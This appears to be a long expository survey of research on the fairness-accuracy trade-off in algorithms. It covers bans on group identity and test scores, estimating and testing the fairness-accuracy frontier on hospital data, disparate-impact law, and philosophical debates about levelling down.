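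Proposition 6 considers a ban on **group identity** and assumes that both groups' best points are achievable. The ban then harms every regulator who respects fairness-accuracy dominance if and only if the inputs are strictly balanced, meaning that each group has a strictly lower error than the other at its own best point. In the balanced variant of the example, a ban would harm even an egalitarian, because both groups' errors would be 0.207 instead of 0.16.

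Under skew, some regulators lose nothing from a ban on using group identity. In the original three-cell example, a regulator who minimises average error while capping the gap between the groups' errors at 0.05 chooses (0.23, 0.28) whether or not group identity is available. But this is a weak argument for a ban, because every regulator with a simple utility would lose from it unless γ_f exactly equalled γ_r.

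For **other inputs**, Proposition 8 shows that if group identity is available, banning any decision-relevant input harms every regulator. An input is decision-relevant if, in each group, it changes the best decision for some people who otherwise look the same. The ban harms every regulator because the worse-off group has its lowest feasible error everywhere on the frontier, and a decision-relevant input lowers that minimum. The input must matter for both groups. If the test in the last example revealed nothing about Blue, Blue's error would stay at 0.5 and an egalitarian would gain nothing from allowing the test.

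In the abstract of the published article, Liang and colleagues write that both kinds of ban are strictly suboptimal when inputs are not group-skewed. Proposition 8 in the working paper, however, requires group identity instead of balance.

### Test scores after the 2023 ruling

A 2020 University of California report found that test scores predicted college success in every demographic group it considered, even after accounting for school grades, so Liang and colleagues treat scores as decision-relevant. When colleges could use race in admissions, Proposition 8 implied that excluding scores harmed every regulator who could blur them differently for each group. In 2023 the US Supreme Court severely limited the use of race in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. Without race, a regulator can again have reason to ban scores, as in the test example, and Liang and colleagues conclude that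 the ruling may give some universities a reason to exclude them.

This could happen, but it depends on skewed inputs and a strong concern about the gap. The University of California announced in 2021 that it would stop using SAT and ACT scores, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy in Algorithm Design*. The announcement came before the ruling, but California had already barred its public universities from considering race.

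*Test-Optional Admissions* (Dessein, Frankel and Kartik, 2023) offers another explanation for why a university might hide scores. In Liang and colleagues' account, the university disagrees with its own admissions officers, whereas here it makes the decisions itself but is worse off when the public disagrees with them. Suppose it wants to admit good fencers with low scores. If no fencer submits a score, the public can judge them only by the fencers' average score, and the disagreement shrinks.

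Dessein and colleagues also give an example in which a ban on considering race leads a college to switch from requiring test scores to ignoring them. The group the college favours has lower scores, and the college can no longer adjust for that directly. We therefore could not tell which model is right from a wave of colleges dropping tests after the ruling.

Proposition 8 concerns errors, but much of the public argument about tests concerns who gets in. Dessein and colleagues cite a 2022 review that found that test-optional policies had only limited effects on diversity. *The Impact of Race-Blind and Test-Optional Admissions on Racial Diversity and Merit* (Sirolly, Ma and Kanoria, 2025) finds that the effects of policies on race and testing vary with how selective a college is.

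### Keeping the predictor and changing the thresholds

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, start from a planner who fills a limited number of places. Social welfare is the sum of the admitted people's outcomes, such as productivity at work, weighted by group. The planner's best policy is to predict outcomes as accurately as possible from all the inputs, including group, and admit people whose prediction exceeds their group's threshold. If Red's outcomes have a weight of 1 and Blue's 1.25, a threshold of 0.5 for Red implies 0.4 for Blue, because 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5.

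Rambachan and colleagues call this "equity irrelevance", meaning that a concern for equity changes the thresholds but never the predictor. It holds even for biased data, provided the planner believes the data contain some signal about the true outcome. The planner can correct the predictions afterwards, for example by adjusting for how much medical costs understate Black patients' needs. The accuracy of this correction depends on the accuracy of the planner's beliefs about the bias.

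A designer who cares about the gap and controls the classifier has no reason to discard data either, because more information can only enlarge the feasible set. The case for banning an input arises when someone else makes the decisions. The group weights matter only because places are scarce. In the three-cell example with group identity and unlimited places, every linear designer chooses (0.13, 0.28), whatever the weights.

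Rambachan and colleagues also consider private firms, some of which discriminate, and a regulator who can only allow or ban the characteristics firms use in their predictions. Each additional characteristic improves prediction but gives discriminating firms another way to screen out the disadvantaged group. If audits disclose the data, the training procedure and the decision rule, the regulator no longer faces this trade-off and can eliminate discrimination while allowing every predictive characteristic except group membership.

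This ban is consistent with Proposition 6 because Rambachan and colleagues assume that group membership adds nothing to prediction once the relevant characteristics are known, and that the regulator's only equity aim is to prevent discrimination. A firm could then use group membership only to discriminate. Liang and colleagues, by contrast, show that using group identity in the garbling can help a regulator even when the hospital wants Blue's error to be high, as long as this bias is not too extreme.

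Gans (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that accurate prediction with group thresholds is better than imposing fairness constraints on algorithms. That conclusion relies on a welfare function with no term for the gap between the groups' errors, so a regulator who values equal errors for their own sake need not accept it. Gans also credits Liang and colleagues with finding potential improvements of 10–30% in accuracy and fairness, but their 2024 working paper contains no such estimate.

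Regulators can also act on the model instead of its inputs. In lending, *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) finds that both the lender and the regulator do better with complex models and targeted explanations than with simple, fully transparent models.

### What the regulator must know and control

Liang and colleagues assume that the regulator knows the hospital's weights. This assumption hardly matters for some pairs. Recommendations that produce (0.31, 0.31) give both groups lower errors than enrolling nobody or everybody, so a hospital with any positive weights would follow them. The weights matter more for the Red-best point, (0.13, 0.48), because enrolling nobody would reduce Blue's error to 0.40. A hospital that weighted Blue's errors more than 5.25 times as heavily as Red's would ignore the recommendations. If the hospital also cared about fairness or used a different loss function,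 the reachable pairs would no longer lie on one side of a straight line.

The freedom to add noise matters more. Suppose the regulator in the test example may use group identity but can only release the test in full or ban it. The choice is again between (0, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5), and an egalitarian bans the test. The claim that excluding test scores was a mistake before 2023 therefore assumes that someone could have added random errors to one racial group's scores. Few colleges would have dared to defend that. The regulator must also keep the original data from the decision-maker. A testing agency could do this more easily than a health regulator, because hospitals create many of their own records.

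The proof of Lemma 1 also assumes unlimited places and only two decisions. When places are scarce, enrolling one patient displaces another, so the hospital cannot consider each recommendation separately. Places are scarce in both college admissions and extra-care programmes. With a third option, such as a follow-up call, the hospital could depart from one recommendation without treating everyone alike. The comparison with having no information would then no longer guarantee that it follows the recommendations.

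## Estimating the frontier and testing a given classifier

To apply these results, a regulator has to locate the frontier. The theory assumes that the distribution of inputs, needs and groups is known, but a hospital has only a sample of past records, which it has to use both to find good classifiers and to measure their errors.

Using the same records to train and test classifiers makes them look better than they are. If no two patients have identical records, a classifier can memorise who needed care and reach (0, 0), zero error for both groups, on the training data, even if the records are of little use for predicting which new patients will need care.

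The distortion can also create a false gap between the groups' errors. Suppose the inputs don't help predict who needs care, and every patient has a 50% chance of needing it. Each cell contains ten Red patients and two Blue ones. The hospital may use group identity, so it gives each group in each cell the decision that was right for most of its members in the training data. The true error is 0.50 for both groups, but the training error averages 0.38 for Red and 0.25 for Blue, because a rule is more likely to fit two patients by luck than ten. An audit on the training data would wrongly find that the classifier serves the larger group worse.

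Testing on new records removes this bias, but the measured gap between the two groups' errors has another. A classifier with a true error of 0.31 in both groups, tested on 1,000 new patients from each, will show an average gap of about 1.7 percentage points, because taking the absolute value makes chance differences in either direction positive.

Even accurate error estimates describe only the classifiers that have been trained. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, He and colleagues separate what known methods achieve from the limit that the data distribution sets for every possible model. Trained classifiers can show that a pair of errors is achievable, but failing to find a better pair does not show that none exists.

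### Tracing the boundary with weighted errors

Because the feasible set is convex, each of its corners minimises α_r e_r + α_b e_b for some pair of weights. Liang and colleagues use this to draw the set for linear classifiers, which enrol a patient when a weighted sum of the inputs passes a cut-off. For each pair of weights, they do the following:

1. Divide the records at random into five equal parts.
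2. Train a linear classifier on four parts to make the weighted error as low as possible.
3. Measure each group's error on the fifth part.
4. Repeat until every part has served as the test set, and average the errors.

They run this for many pairs of weights and take the convex hull of the results, the smallest convex set containing them all.

Without some negative weights, the procedure would miss the part of the frontier where both errors rise. In the three-cell example, weights of −0.375 on Red's error and 1 on Blue's identify the edge that starts at the Blue-best point. Under misclassification loss, a negative weight on a group's error has the same effect as reversing that group's labels and training with a positive weight.

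Finding the best linear classifier exactly in step 2 takes too much computing time, so Liang and colleagues replace the count of mistakes with hinge loss, a penalty that grows with a patient's distance on the wrong side of the cut-off. The classifier that minimises this penalty may not make the fewest mistakes, so the true frontier may lie below the estimated one. Taking the convex hull biases the estimate downward, because it favours points whose measured errors are low by chance. The two biases may not cancel, and the method gives no margin of error for the estimated frontier.

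### Estimation by directions

Liu and Molinari supply the margin of error. They describe the feasible set by its support function, which measures how far the set extends in each direction. With the signs reversed, this is the lowest achievable weighted error. For finitely many cells, it equals

α_r e_r(0) + α_b e_b(0) + Σ_x min(0, α_r Δ_r(x) + α_b Δ_b(x)),

because the best rule gives a cell decision 1 only if that lowers the weighted error. In the three-cell example with weights of 2 and 1, enrolling nobody gives 1.50. Enrolling cell 2 takes off 0.76, and the other cells offer no gain. The result is 0.74, the value on the edge between the Red-best and Blue-best points.

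The formula also shows how noise produces false gains. Suppose that enrolling a cell has no true effect on the weighted error, but the estimate is equally likely to be 0.02 too high or 0.02 too low. Taking the minimum discards the high estimates and keeps the low ones, which produces an average estimated gain of 0.01.

The 2025 version of Liu and Molinari's paper uses debiased machine learning, which makes the estimate less sensitive to mistakes in the predictions. This is possible because the support function can be written, as Liu and colleagues do, so that the predictions only determine which decision each patient gets, and the losses come from the patients' actual outcomes. A small mistake in a prediction changes the decision only for patients near the cut-off, for whom both decisions are almost equally good. If patients are spread smoothly around the cut-off, halving the prediction errors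 cuts the resulting loss to about a quarter. Debiased methods normally also learn the predictions on one part of the data and apply them to another.

Once the support function has a known sampling distribution, a regulator can test claims about the frontier. One such claim is that a ban on using group identity would harm every regulator, which is true if inputs are strictly balanced. To test it, Liu and Molinari subtract Blue's error from Red's at each group's best point and multiply the two differences. The product is negative only if each group does strictly better than the other at its own best point. It is −0.35 × −0.05 = 0.0175 in the three-cell example and −0.23 × 0.07 = −0.0161 in the balanced variant. A product clearly below zero is evidence against a ban, but a product that could be zero or positive does not show that a ban is harmless. The 2024 version of the test works poorly if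 both differences are close to zero, because the product then hardly responds to small changes in either, and the normal approximation behind the test becomes inaccurate.

Another test checks whether a classifier is on the frontier. It compares the feasible set with the set of all pairs, feasible or not, that are at least as good as the classifier's on both errors and the gap. Liu and Molinari prove, for smoothly distributed inputs, that the classifier is on the frontier if and only if some straight line separates the two sets. At (0.31, 0.31), the line through the rising edge separates them, because the only pairs at least as good are equal pairs with errors of 0.31 or less, and none lies above the line. At (0.35, 0.45), no line works, because (0.23, 0.28) is both better and feasible. The test measures how far the two sets overlap in each direction and takes the smallest overlap. A value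 too large to be due to chance shows that a better classifier exists.

Liu and Molinari also estimate the straight-line distance from a classifier's pair to the smallest-gap point. This distance is 0.085 for the Blue-best point in the three-cell example. It is hard to use in a policy argument because it combines an 8-point rise in Red's error with a 3-point rise in Blue's.

### Testing one classifier on a split sample

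Often a regulator only needs to know whether the classifier in use could be better. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, propose a test for this that does not require estimating the frontier. The null hypothesis is that no permitted classifier is more accurate for both groups and also has a smaller gap. The test has four steps:

1. Split the records at random into a training set and a test set.
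2. Use the training set to find a candidate classifier, by any reasonable method.
3. On the test set, test separately whether the candidate is more accurate for Red, more accurate for Blue, and fairer. The p-value for this split is the largest of the three, so the candidate has to pass all three tests.
4. Repeat with new random splits and take the median p-value. Reject the null hypothesis if the median is below half the chosen significance level, such as 0.025 for a 5% test.

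The p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable to the candidate as the one observed, if the candidate is no improvement. Auerbach and colleagues compute it by the bootstrap, which resamples the test set many times with replacement to measure how much the results vary.

Halving the significance level accounts for all the splits reusing the same records. If the null hypothesis is true, each split has at most a 2.5% chance of a p-value below 0.025, so on average at most 2.5% of the splits have one. The median p-value can be below 0.025 only if at least half of the splits have p-values that low. By Markov's inequality, the chance of this is at most 2.5% divided by one half, or 5%.

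Using the median also makes cheating harder. An analyst who ran 20 independent tests of a true null hypothesis at the 5% level, and reported only the smallest p-value, would have a 64% chance of a false finding. Splits of one dataset are not independent, but an analyst has a similar incentive to report only the most favorable one. Auerbach and colleagues model an analyst who wants to reject the null hypothesis and can rerun the procedure before choosing which p-value to report. They prove that combining p-values across splits makes a false rejection less likely than using a single split.

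The fairness condition is often the hardest to pass. If the same group is worse off under both classifiers, the change in the gap is one group's change in error minus the other's, so it includes the sampling noise of both. If each group's change has a standard error of 1 point, the change in the gap has a standard error of 1.4 points.

A regulator can set a minimum size for the improvements, for example by asking whether the gap could shrink by at least 20%. The set of permitted classifiers can reflect real constraints, such as a limited number of places. Accuracy and fairness can be measured differently, including by the share of selected people who are truly positive, which can't be expressed as a group error. Liu and Molinari's 2024 test is narrower because it compares the classifier with every possible rule and uses the same loss for accuracy and fairness.

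Because Auerbach and colleagues require strict gains for both groups, their test can miss a classifier that is off the frontier. In the three-cell example with group identity, a hospital with errors of 0.13 for Red and 0.40 for Blue could lower Blue's error to 0.28 and narrow the gap, but Red's error is already at its minimum, so the test misses this. The regulator can avoid the problem by allowing a small loss, such as a 1% fall in Red's accuracy.

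Failing to reject the null hypothesis is weak evidence that a classifier is efficient. The sample may be too small, or the method in step 2 may be bad at finding alternatives. Even with enough data, the test misses an improvement if that method doesn't come close enough to finding it.

### Two hospital datasets

Liang and colleagues applied the weighted-error procedure and an adapted version of the split-sample test to two sets of hospital records. One, which Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, comes from a programme of extra care. The other, which Strack and colleagues published in 2014, covers patients with diabetes. The figures come from the 2024 working paper, which estimated each group's best point by training a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on that group's records alone. None of the classifiers used the patient's group as an input.

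| | Extra-care programme | Diabetes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Records | 48,784 | 101,766 |
| Input variables | 149 | 25 |
| Outcome to predict | More than six active chronic illnesses in the next year | Readmission to hospital |
| Order of the errors | (Black, White) | (women, men) |
| Best point for the first group | (0.042, 0.019) | (0.393, 0.394) |
| Best point for the second group | (0.049, 0.018) | (0.393, 0.393) |
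| Property tested | Skew towards White patients | Errors within 1 point of each other at both best points |
| Median p-value, all classifiers | Below 0.0001 | 0.0437 |
| Median p-value, linear classifiers | Below 0.0001 | Below 0.0001 |

The evidence for skew in the extra-care data is strong. The test rejects the hypothesis that, under the rule trained for Black patients, White patients' error is at least as high as Black patients'. This result holds for both kinds of classifier at any usual significance level.

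For linear classifiers, Liang and colleagues also conclude that the two groups' best points in these data are practically the same, because each group's error differs by less than one percentage point between them. But one point is a large difference when White patients' error is only about 2%. In the random forest estimates, Black patients' error also differs by less than a point between the two rules, but it is a sixth higher under the rule trained for White patients. The hospital's choice of rule therefore matters more to Black patients than that conclusion implies.

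The diabetes data show almost no trade-off between the two groups' errors. The evidence for this is somewhat weaker when all classifiers are allowed, because the median p-value of 0.0437 passes the test at the 10% level but not at the 5% level. Nearly equal errors are also little evidence that the predictions are good. About 46% of these patients returned to hospital, so predicting no readmissions would be wrong about 46% of the time, compared with 39% for the random forest.

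Even when inputs are skewed, the classifier in use may not have reached the point where fairness and accuracy conflict. Auerbach and colleagues tested the hospital's extra-care algorithm and rejected the hypothesis that no algorithm could improve on both its accuracy and its fairness. They found that the hospital could have treated Black patients much more fairly without any loss of accuracy, but could not establish that large gains in accuracy were possible without a loss of fairness. Liu and Molinari also re-evaluated algorithms for hospital care management and found alternatives on the frontier that were both fairer and more accurate.

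### How limited data affect each group

A designer who knows which point on the frontier to aim for will still miss it, because the classifier has to be trained on a sample. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* studies how far and in which direction the designer misses when a single linear regression model, with squared loss, must serve both groups. The designer chooses a weight λ and wants to minimise λe_r + (1 − λ)e_b.

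Suppose there is one input, with mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups. Each unit of it raises the outcome by 1 in Red and by 3 in Blue, and the noise has variance 1. With λ = ½, the best common coefficient is 2, and the error is 2 in each group. Suppose also that the designer knows both groups' coefficients, but the sample overstates the input's variance in Blue by 50%. Blue's coefficient then gets too much weight, which raises the fitted coefficient to 2.2. The error becomes 2.44 in Red and 1.64 in Blue. The average error rises by only 0.04, but the two groups' errors now differ by 0.80, when the designer wanted them to be equal.

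The average barely changes because it is nearly flat around its minimum, while each group's error is still rising or falling steeply there. A developer who monitors only the overall objective could therefore miss a large shift in error between the groups. The same pattern appears in logistic regression and related models, as an appendix shows.

The best way to fit the model depends on whether the designer knows the spread of people's characteristics. A lender may know it from having the characteristics of all its applicants, even if it has repayment outcomes for only a few. It should then estimate each group's coefficients separately and combine them using that spread. If the lender doesn't know the spread, ordinary least squares on the weighted data is the best method in the worst case, up to a constant factor.

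The paper also derives how many people to sample from each group. If uncertainty about the coefficients adds A/n_r + B/n_b to the loss, where n_r and n_b are the sample sizes, the best ratio of n_r to n_b is √A to √B. If A is four times B, for example, Red should have twice as many observations as Blue. This is Neyman allocation, a standard rule in survey sampling, and here it gives more observations to groups with a larger weight in the objective and noisier outcomes. If the groups' coefficients are very different, errors in estimating the spread of the inputs matter more, and the best sample sizes are closer to equal.

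The estimated frontier as a whole approaches the true one at the usual statistical rate, so quadrupling both samples halves the bound on the error. But weights between 0 and 1 trace the whole frontier only when the inputs are balanced. When they are skewed, as in the extra-care data, the bound does not cover the part of the frontier where both errors rise.

### When outcomes are missing

Both hospital datasets record the outcome for every patient. But a lender observes repayment only for the people it lends to, and a court observes offending on bail only for the defendants it releases. Error rates among these people can be poor estimates of the error rates among all applicants or defendants.

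Liu and colleagues show how to test a classifier without assuming anything about the missing outcomes. They consider the best case for the classifier, in which all its decisions about people with missing outcomes were right. If another classifier is better even in that case, it is better whatever the missing outcomes were.

For example, suppose 100 Red applicants have identical records and the current classifier rejects them all. Loan officers had previously approved 80 of them, and 60 of those repaid. The assumption most favorable to the classifier is that the other 20 would have defaulted. Even then, rejecting everyone is wrong 60 times and approving everyone is wrong 40 times, so approval is more accurate whatever the other 20 would have done. If the officers had instead approved 60, of whom 45 repaid, the same assumption would make rejection wrong 45 times and approval wrong 55 times.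 The data would then not show which is more accurate, although the observed repayment rate is 75% in both cases.

Liu and colleagues prove that it is enough to check this one assumption when the loss is misclassification and fairness is measured by equal selection rates. If an improvement is found under this assumption, a single alternative classifier lowers both groups' errors under every possible pattern of missing outcomes, without widening the gap in selection rates. Their method finds the alternative that maximizes the guaranteed gain for whichever group gains less.

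The method needs past decisions to have produced some good and some bad outcomes for every type of record. A lender whose software has always rejected certain applicants therefore cannot use it for them. For other losses, Liu and colleagues assume that among people with the same recorded characteristics, selection was unrelated to the outcome. They can then reweight the data so that an applicant who had a 25% chance of approval counts four times. The assumption is strong if loan officers or judges saw information missing from the records. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues were still preparing software and applications of the method to real data.

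### Less discriminatory alternatives in law

American discrimination law gives these tests a practical use. A policy has a disparate impact if it harms one protected group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. As Auerbach and colleagues described the law in January 2025, a typical case had three stages:

1. The evidence had to show that the policy harmed a protected group disproportionately.
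2. The organisation could answer that the policy was necessary for a legitimate interest.
3. The policy was still impermissible if a valid alternative would serve that interest and discriminate less.

In employment cases under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the opposing parties supplied the evidence. Under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money, the funding agency was responsible for investigating. For a hospital with Medicare funding, that agency would probably have been the Department of Health and Human Services.

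The tests address the third stage. If the split-sample test rejects, that is evidence that the permitted class contains an alternative with improvements of at least the stated size. The size could matter in court, because federal appeals courts disagreed about whether a disparity had to be large enough to matter in practice. In a 2017 count that Auerbach and colleagues cite, six circuits endorsed considering practical importance and three opposed it.

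A rejection by Liu and Molinari's 2024 test shows only that some classifier would be better, and the organisation may not be able to use that classifier. The extra-care programme automatically enrolled 3% of patients, and a rule that enrolled 10% would not be a realistic alternative. Auerbach and colleagues' test can exclude such rules from the start.

Even if a rule is on the fairness-accuracy frontier, a legal alternative may exist. The frontier protects each group's accuracy separately, whereas an organisation's legitimate interest may be its overall accuracy or profit. In the three-cell example with equally large groups, the Red-best rule is on the frontier, although the Blue-best rule has both a lower overall error and a smaller gap. A hospital could not successfully defend the Red-best rule as necessary for overall accuracy, even though the rule would pass a test of whether it is on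 the frontier. Auerbach and colleagues note that their procedure also works with a single measure of accuracy, which would fit such a case better.

Both tests also take as their null hypothesis that the current classifier cannot be improved. This favours the organisation when records are scarce, and they are often scarcest for the minority group the law is meant to protect.

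## Making both groups worse off to close a gap

A classifier can be on the fairness-accuracy frontier even when another available rule has lower errors for both groups. By Corollary 1, this happens when inputs are skewed. In the three-cell example, the hospital can close the gap by moving from (0.23, 0.28) to (0.31, 0.31), which raises both errors. If it may use group identity, it can move from (0.13, 0.28) to (0.28, 0.28), which raises Red's error and leaves Blue's unchanged. Philosophers call such changes levelling down and disagree about whether there is anything good in them.

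### The objection

Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, gave the levelling-down objection its name. It can be set out as an argument:

1. A change that harms some people and helps nobody is not better in any respect.
2. If equality has value in itself, removing an inequality is always better in one respect, however it happens.
3. Some changes remove an inequality by harming some people and helping nobody.
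4. Equality therefore has no value in itself.

Parfit's most vivid case is blinding the sighted without giving their eyes to the blind. The objection is that nothing about this is good. Most egalitarians would say that it is terrible overall, because they care about well-being as well as equality, but that doesn't answer the objection.

People who value equality only for its effects, such as less envy, can accept the conclusion. To separate the two views, Parfit imagines a world whose two halves do not know of each other. Well-being is 100 in one half and 200 in the other. In the alternative, everyone is at 140. Anyone who prefers the alternative because it is more equal must think inequality is bad in itself.

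The argument is about people, whereas error pairs describe groups. Suppose each group has 2,000 members, and the hospital reaches (0.31, 0.31) by enrolling a quarter of cell 3. The change helps 20 Red and 45 Blue patients who need care and would otherwise have missed out. It also enrols 180 Red and 105 Blue patients who do not need care, which is more than four mistakes for every patient helped. The claim that the change "helps nobody" is therefore true only of expected losses, because someone who knew only which group they belonged to would expect to be worse off in either group.

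### Accepting or resisting the conclusion

Parfit's alternative to valuing equality is the Priority View, which holds that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are in absolute terms. Parfit compares the worse off to people at high altitude, who find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

If we treat each group as one person, a designer who holds the Priority View might minimise e_r² + e_b². This sum rises from 0.131 at (0.23, 0.28) to 0.192 at (0.31, 0.31), so the designer rejects the move, and would reject any other levelling down. No simple utility represents this view. For example, with weights of 1 on each group's error and 0.5 on the gap, cutting Red's error by a point is worth 0.5 when Blue has the higher error and 1.5 when Red does, whereas on the Priority View the value of the cut depends only on Red's own error.

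Parfit thought that the objection had great force but was not decisive. Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, rejects its first premise, which rests on what he calls "the Slogan," the idea that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect if it is worse for nobody. He compares two afterlives. In the first, saints fare better than sinners. In the second, saints fare just as well as in the first, but sinners fare even better than saints. The second is worse for nobody, yet most people would find something bad about it. Temkin concludes that a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world where half are, though not better overall.

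Temkin, following the philosopher Ingmar Persson, also uses the argument against the Priority View. Prioritarians think an outcome is better when a given benefit goes to a worse-off person rather than a better-off one, even though the total benefit is the same, so they too judge outcomes by more than how much people benefit.

The afterlife example shows that the Slogan is not a safe general principle, but it supports equality less strongly, because it relies on what saints and sinners deserve, and no patient deserves a wrong decision. Someone can reject the Slogan and still see nothing good in blinding the sighted.

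Other egalitarians reject the second premise. The philosopher Andrew Mason defended conditional egalitarianism, which holds that equality has value in itself, but only when it benefits at least one person. *A Note on Conditional Egalitarianism* (2007) argues that this reply is not plausible. A designer who applies the view to error pairs, giving the gap a large weight except when one pair Pareto-dominates the other, can also rank three pairs in a circle, as the accuracy-first ranking does.

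Such a circle always exists if γ_f exceeds either accuracy weight. If γ_f is below both, ignoring the gap never changes the ranking. The training method in *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) avoids the circle by choosing the model on the Pareto frontier that scores best on a given fairness measure. In the three-cell example, it would choose the model at (0.23, 0.28).

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, mention another reply, which the philosophers Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen call the common good conception of equality. It measures how far each outcome is from an ideal in which everyone has an equal share of the most well-being available. If the groups in the three-cell example are the same size, the lowest average error is 0.255, so the ideal is (0.255, 0.255). Each group's error is 0.025 from the ideal at (0.23, 0.28)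 and 0.055 from it at (0.31, 0.31), so on this conception equality itself is a reason against levelling down.

With group identity, the ideal is (0.205, 0.205). At both (0.13, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.28), each group's error differs from the ideal by 0.075, so the two points tie on ordinary distance. For the principle to favour (0.13, 0.28), as Christiano and Braynen intend, an error above the ideal must count for more than an error the same amount below it.

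### What each view allows a designer to prefer

Parfit distinguishes Strong Egalitarians, who think levelling down sometimes makes things better overall, from Moderates, who think it never does. For simple utilities, the Pareto condition on γ_f separates the two views.

| View | Is levelling down better in any respect? | Rankings of error pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Priority View | No | Lower e_r² + e_b², or another sum in which each error counts for more as it grows |
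| Moderate egalitarian | Yes | Simple utilities with γ_f below both accuracy weights |
| Strong egalitarian | Yes | Simple utilities with γ_f above either accuracy weight, or the egalitarian preference |
| Conditional egalitarian | No | The same simple utilities as the Moderate, if the ranking is to avoid circles |
| Common good conception | No | Any ranking that respects Pareto dominance and prefers smaller departures from the ideal |

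A Strong Egalitarian does not have to approve of every case. For example, a designer with weights of 1, 1 and 1.5 would raise Red's error alone to close the gap, but would not raise both groups' errors.

Moderates can still give up a good deal of well-being for equality. Parfit's Moderate prefers half the population at 100 and half at 200 to everyone at 100, but prefers everyone at 100 to half at 70 and half at 200. If each half's well-being has a weight of 1, any weight between 0.54 and 1 on the gap produces both preferences. Parfit explains that the position is stable because, when inequality grows without making anyone worse off, the increase must come from somebody's gain, so the gain and the loss of equality rise together.

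In the limiting case, the choice is between (0.28, 0.28) and (0.13, 0.28), so one group's error can fall without raising the other's. Parfit finds three answers in one book by John Rawls to the corresponding question of whether it is better for one of two equally well-off people to gain if the other's position stays the same. Rawls prefers equality in one passage and the gain in another, and one of his diagrams implies indifference. A designer who considers only the worst group's error is indifferent between the two pairs. One who breaks ties by the smaller error chooses (0.13, 0.28), and Parfit takes this tie-breaking rule to be Rawls's true view.

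The way a designer measures inequality can make the limit much tighter. Temkin favours adding up the undeserved differences between all pairs of people. *Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality* argues that a version of the objection then leaves inequality with minimal weight. This could happen because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of people. With n people in each group, there are n² differences between the groups. Making every Red member one point worse off adds n points of harm but removes n² points of difference, so a Moderate must give each difference a weight below 1/n. A gap between average errors does not grow with the population, so γ_f avoids this problem.

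A ranking does not reveal whether a designer values equality in itself, because the cost in a simple utility can be rewritten:

γ_r e_r + γ_b e_b + γ_f |e_r − e_b| = (γ_r − γ_f) e_r + (γ_b − γ_f) e_b + 2γ_f max(e_r, e_b).

If γ_f is below both accuracy weights, every coefficient on the right is positive. The same designer can therefore claim either to dislike gaps or to care especially about the worse-off group. Parfit (2012) argued that a theory's reasons matter even when its overall verdicts are sensible, because we should reject a theory that makes implausible claims about what makes outcomes better. That is a fair demand on a moral theory, but a regulator choosing a classifier can leave open which reason is right as long as γ_f stays below both weights.

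### How often fairness methods level down

Lily Hu and Yiling Chen showed in 2020 that tightening a parity constraint on a support vector machine, a standard kind of classifier, can reduce both groups' welfare.

In 2022, Dominik Zietlow and colleagues examined fairness methods for image classifiers. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, most methods narrowed the gap in recall (the true-positive rate) by lowering average recall in every group. None of the published methods they analysed measured error rates on held-out data, although large image models make almost no errors on their training data. The gaps probably narrowed because the models got worse overall.

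Mittelstadt and colleagues ran their own tests with two popular toolkits. With Fairlearn, they trained decision trees on the Adult dataset under three separate constraints: equal selection rates, true-positive rates and true-negative rates. With IBM's AI Fairness 360, they reweighted the records in a German credit dataset. Each time, the rate rose for the disadvantaged group and fell for the advantaged group.

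This was not strictly levelling down, because one group gained. Mittelstadt and colleagues object that the other group's loss was often unnecessary. A method that equalizes rates with the least loss of accuracy changes the least certain decisions, which occur in both groups. It therefore raises one group's rate and lowers the other's, even if raising the first group's rate alone would also have closed the gap.

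One proposed alternative is to set a minimum rate for every group. On the Adult data, this could raise women's selection rate to the level it reached under equal selection rates, without lowering men's rate or accuracy. These results are for the training data. The remedy also assumes there are enough places, since a hospital that enrols a fixed 3% of patients can't enrol more of one group without enrolling fewer of the other.

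Later work suggests that levelling down depends heavily on the method. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) measured how often a gain in fairness hid a deterioration in the model. The rate was 69.9% across all methods, compared with 55.0% for pairs of ordinary models that differed only in their random seed. Almost all of the difference came from threshold optimisation, which lowered performance by a similar amount in every subgroup. Threshold optimisation imposes equalised odds, so no group can have better error rates than are achievable for the group that is hardest to predict.

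*Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (2026) reports the share of the worst-served group's genuine matches that are found when false matches are held at one in 1,000. A method called FALCON raised this share in six of nine combinations of dataset and model, left it unchanged in two and lowered it by 0.001 in one. Another method, FairCal, lowered it in four of the nine.

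In simulations of online advertising, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that parity rules could make some groups worse off and none better off when competition between advertisers had large spillovers. Holding the total number of important adverts fixed prevented this. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested real adverts under a system that Meta had introduced to comply with a legal settlement. The system improved the fairness metrics that the settlement required, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw adverts for opportunities. The settlement did not require the total number of these adverts shown to stay the same.

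Other recent work attributes the problem to the objective. In the model of *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), giving more weight to the worst-off group never lowers any group's acceptance rate, but giving more weight to the gap can lower the advantaged group's. *Yielding Fairness* (2026) points out that a penalty on the absolute gap can be reduced by making the better-off group worse off, and that a cap on each group's level can prevent this. Applied to errors, a cap of 0.28 for each group would allow (0.23, 0.28) but not (0.31, 0.31).

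### Stigma and pressure

Levelling down may have benefits that error rates don't measure. Wolff (2000), in *Levelling Down*, argues that when an inequality has a symbolic meaning, levelling down is sometimes right even if it does not improve the position of the worst off. For example, a hospital that knowingly accepts more mistakes for Blue patients may be treating them as second-class.

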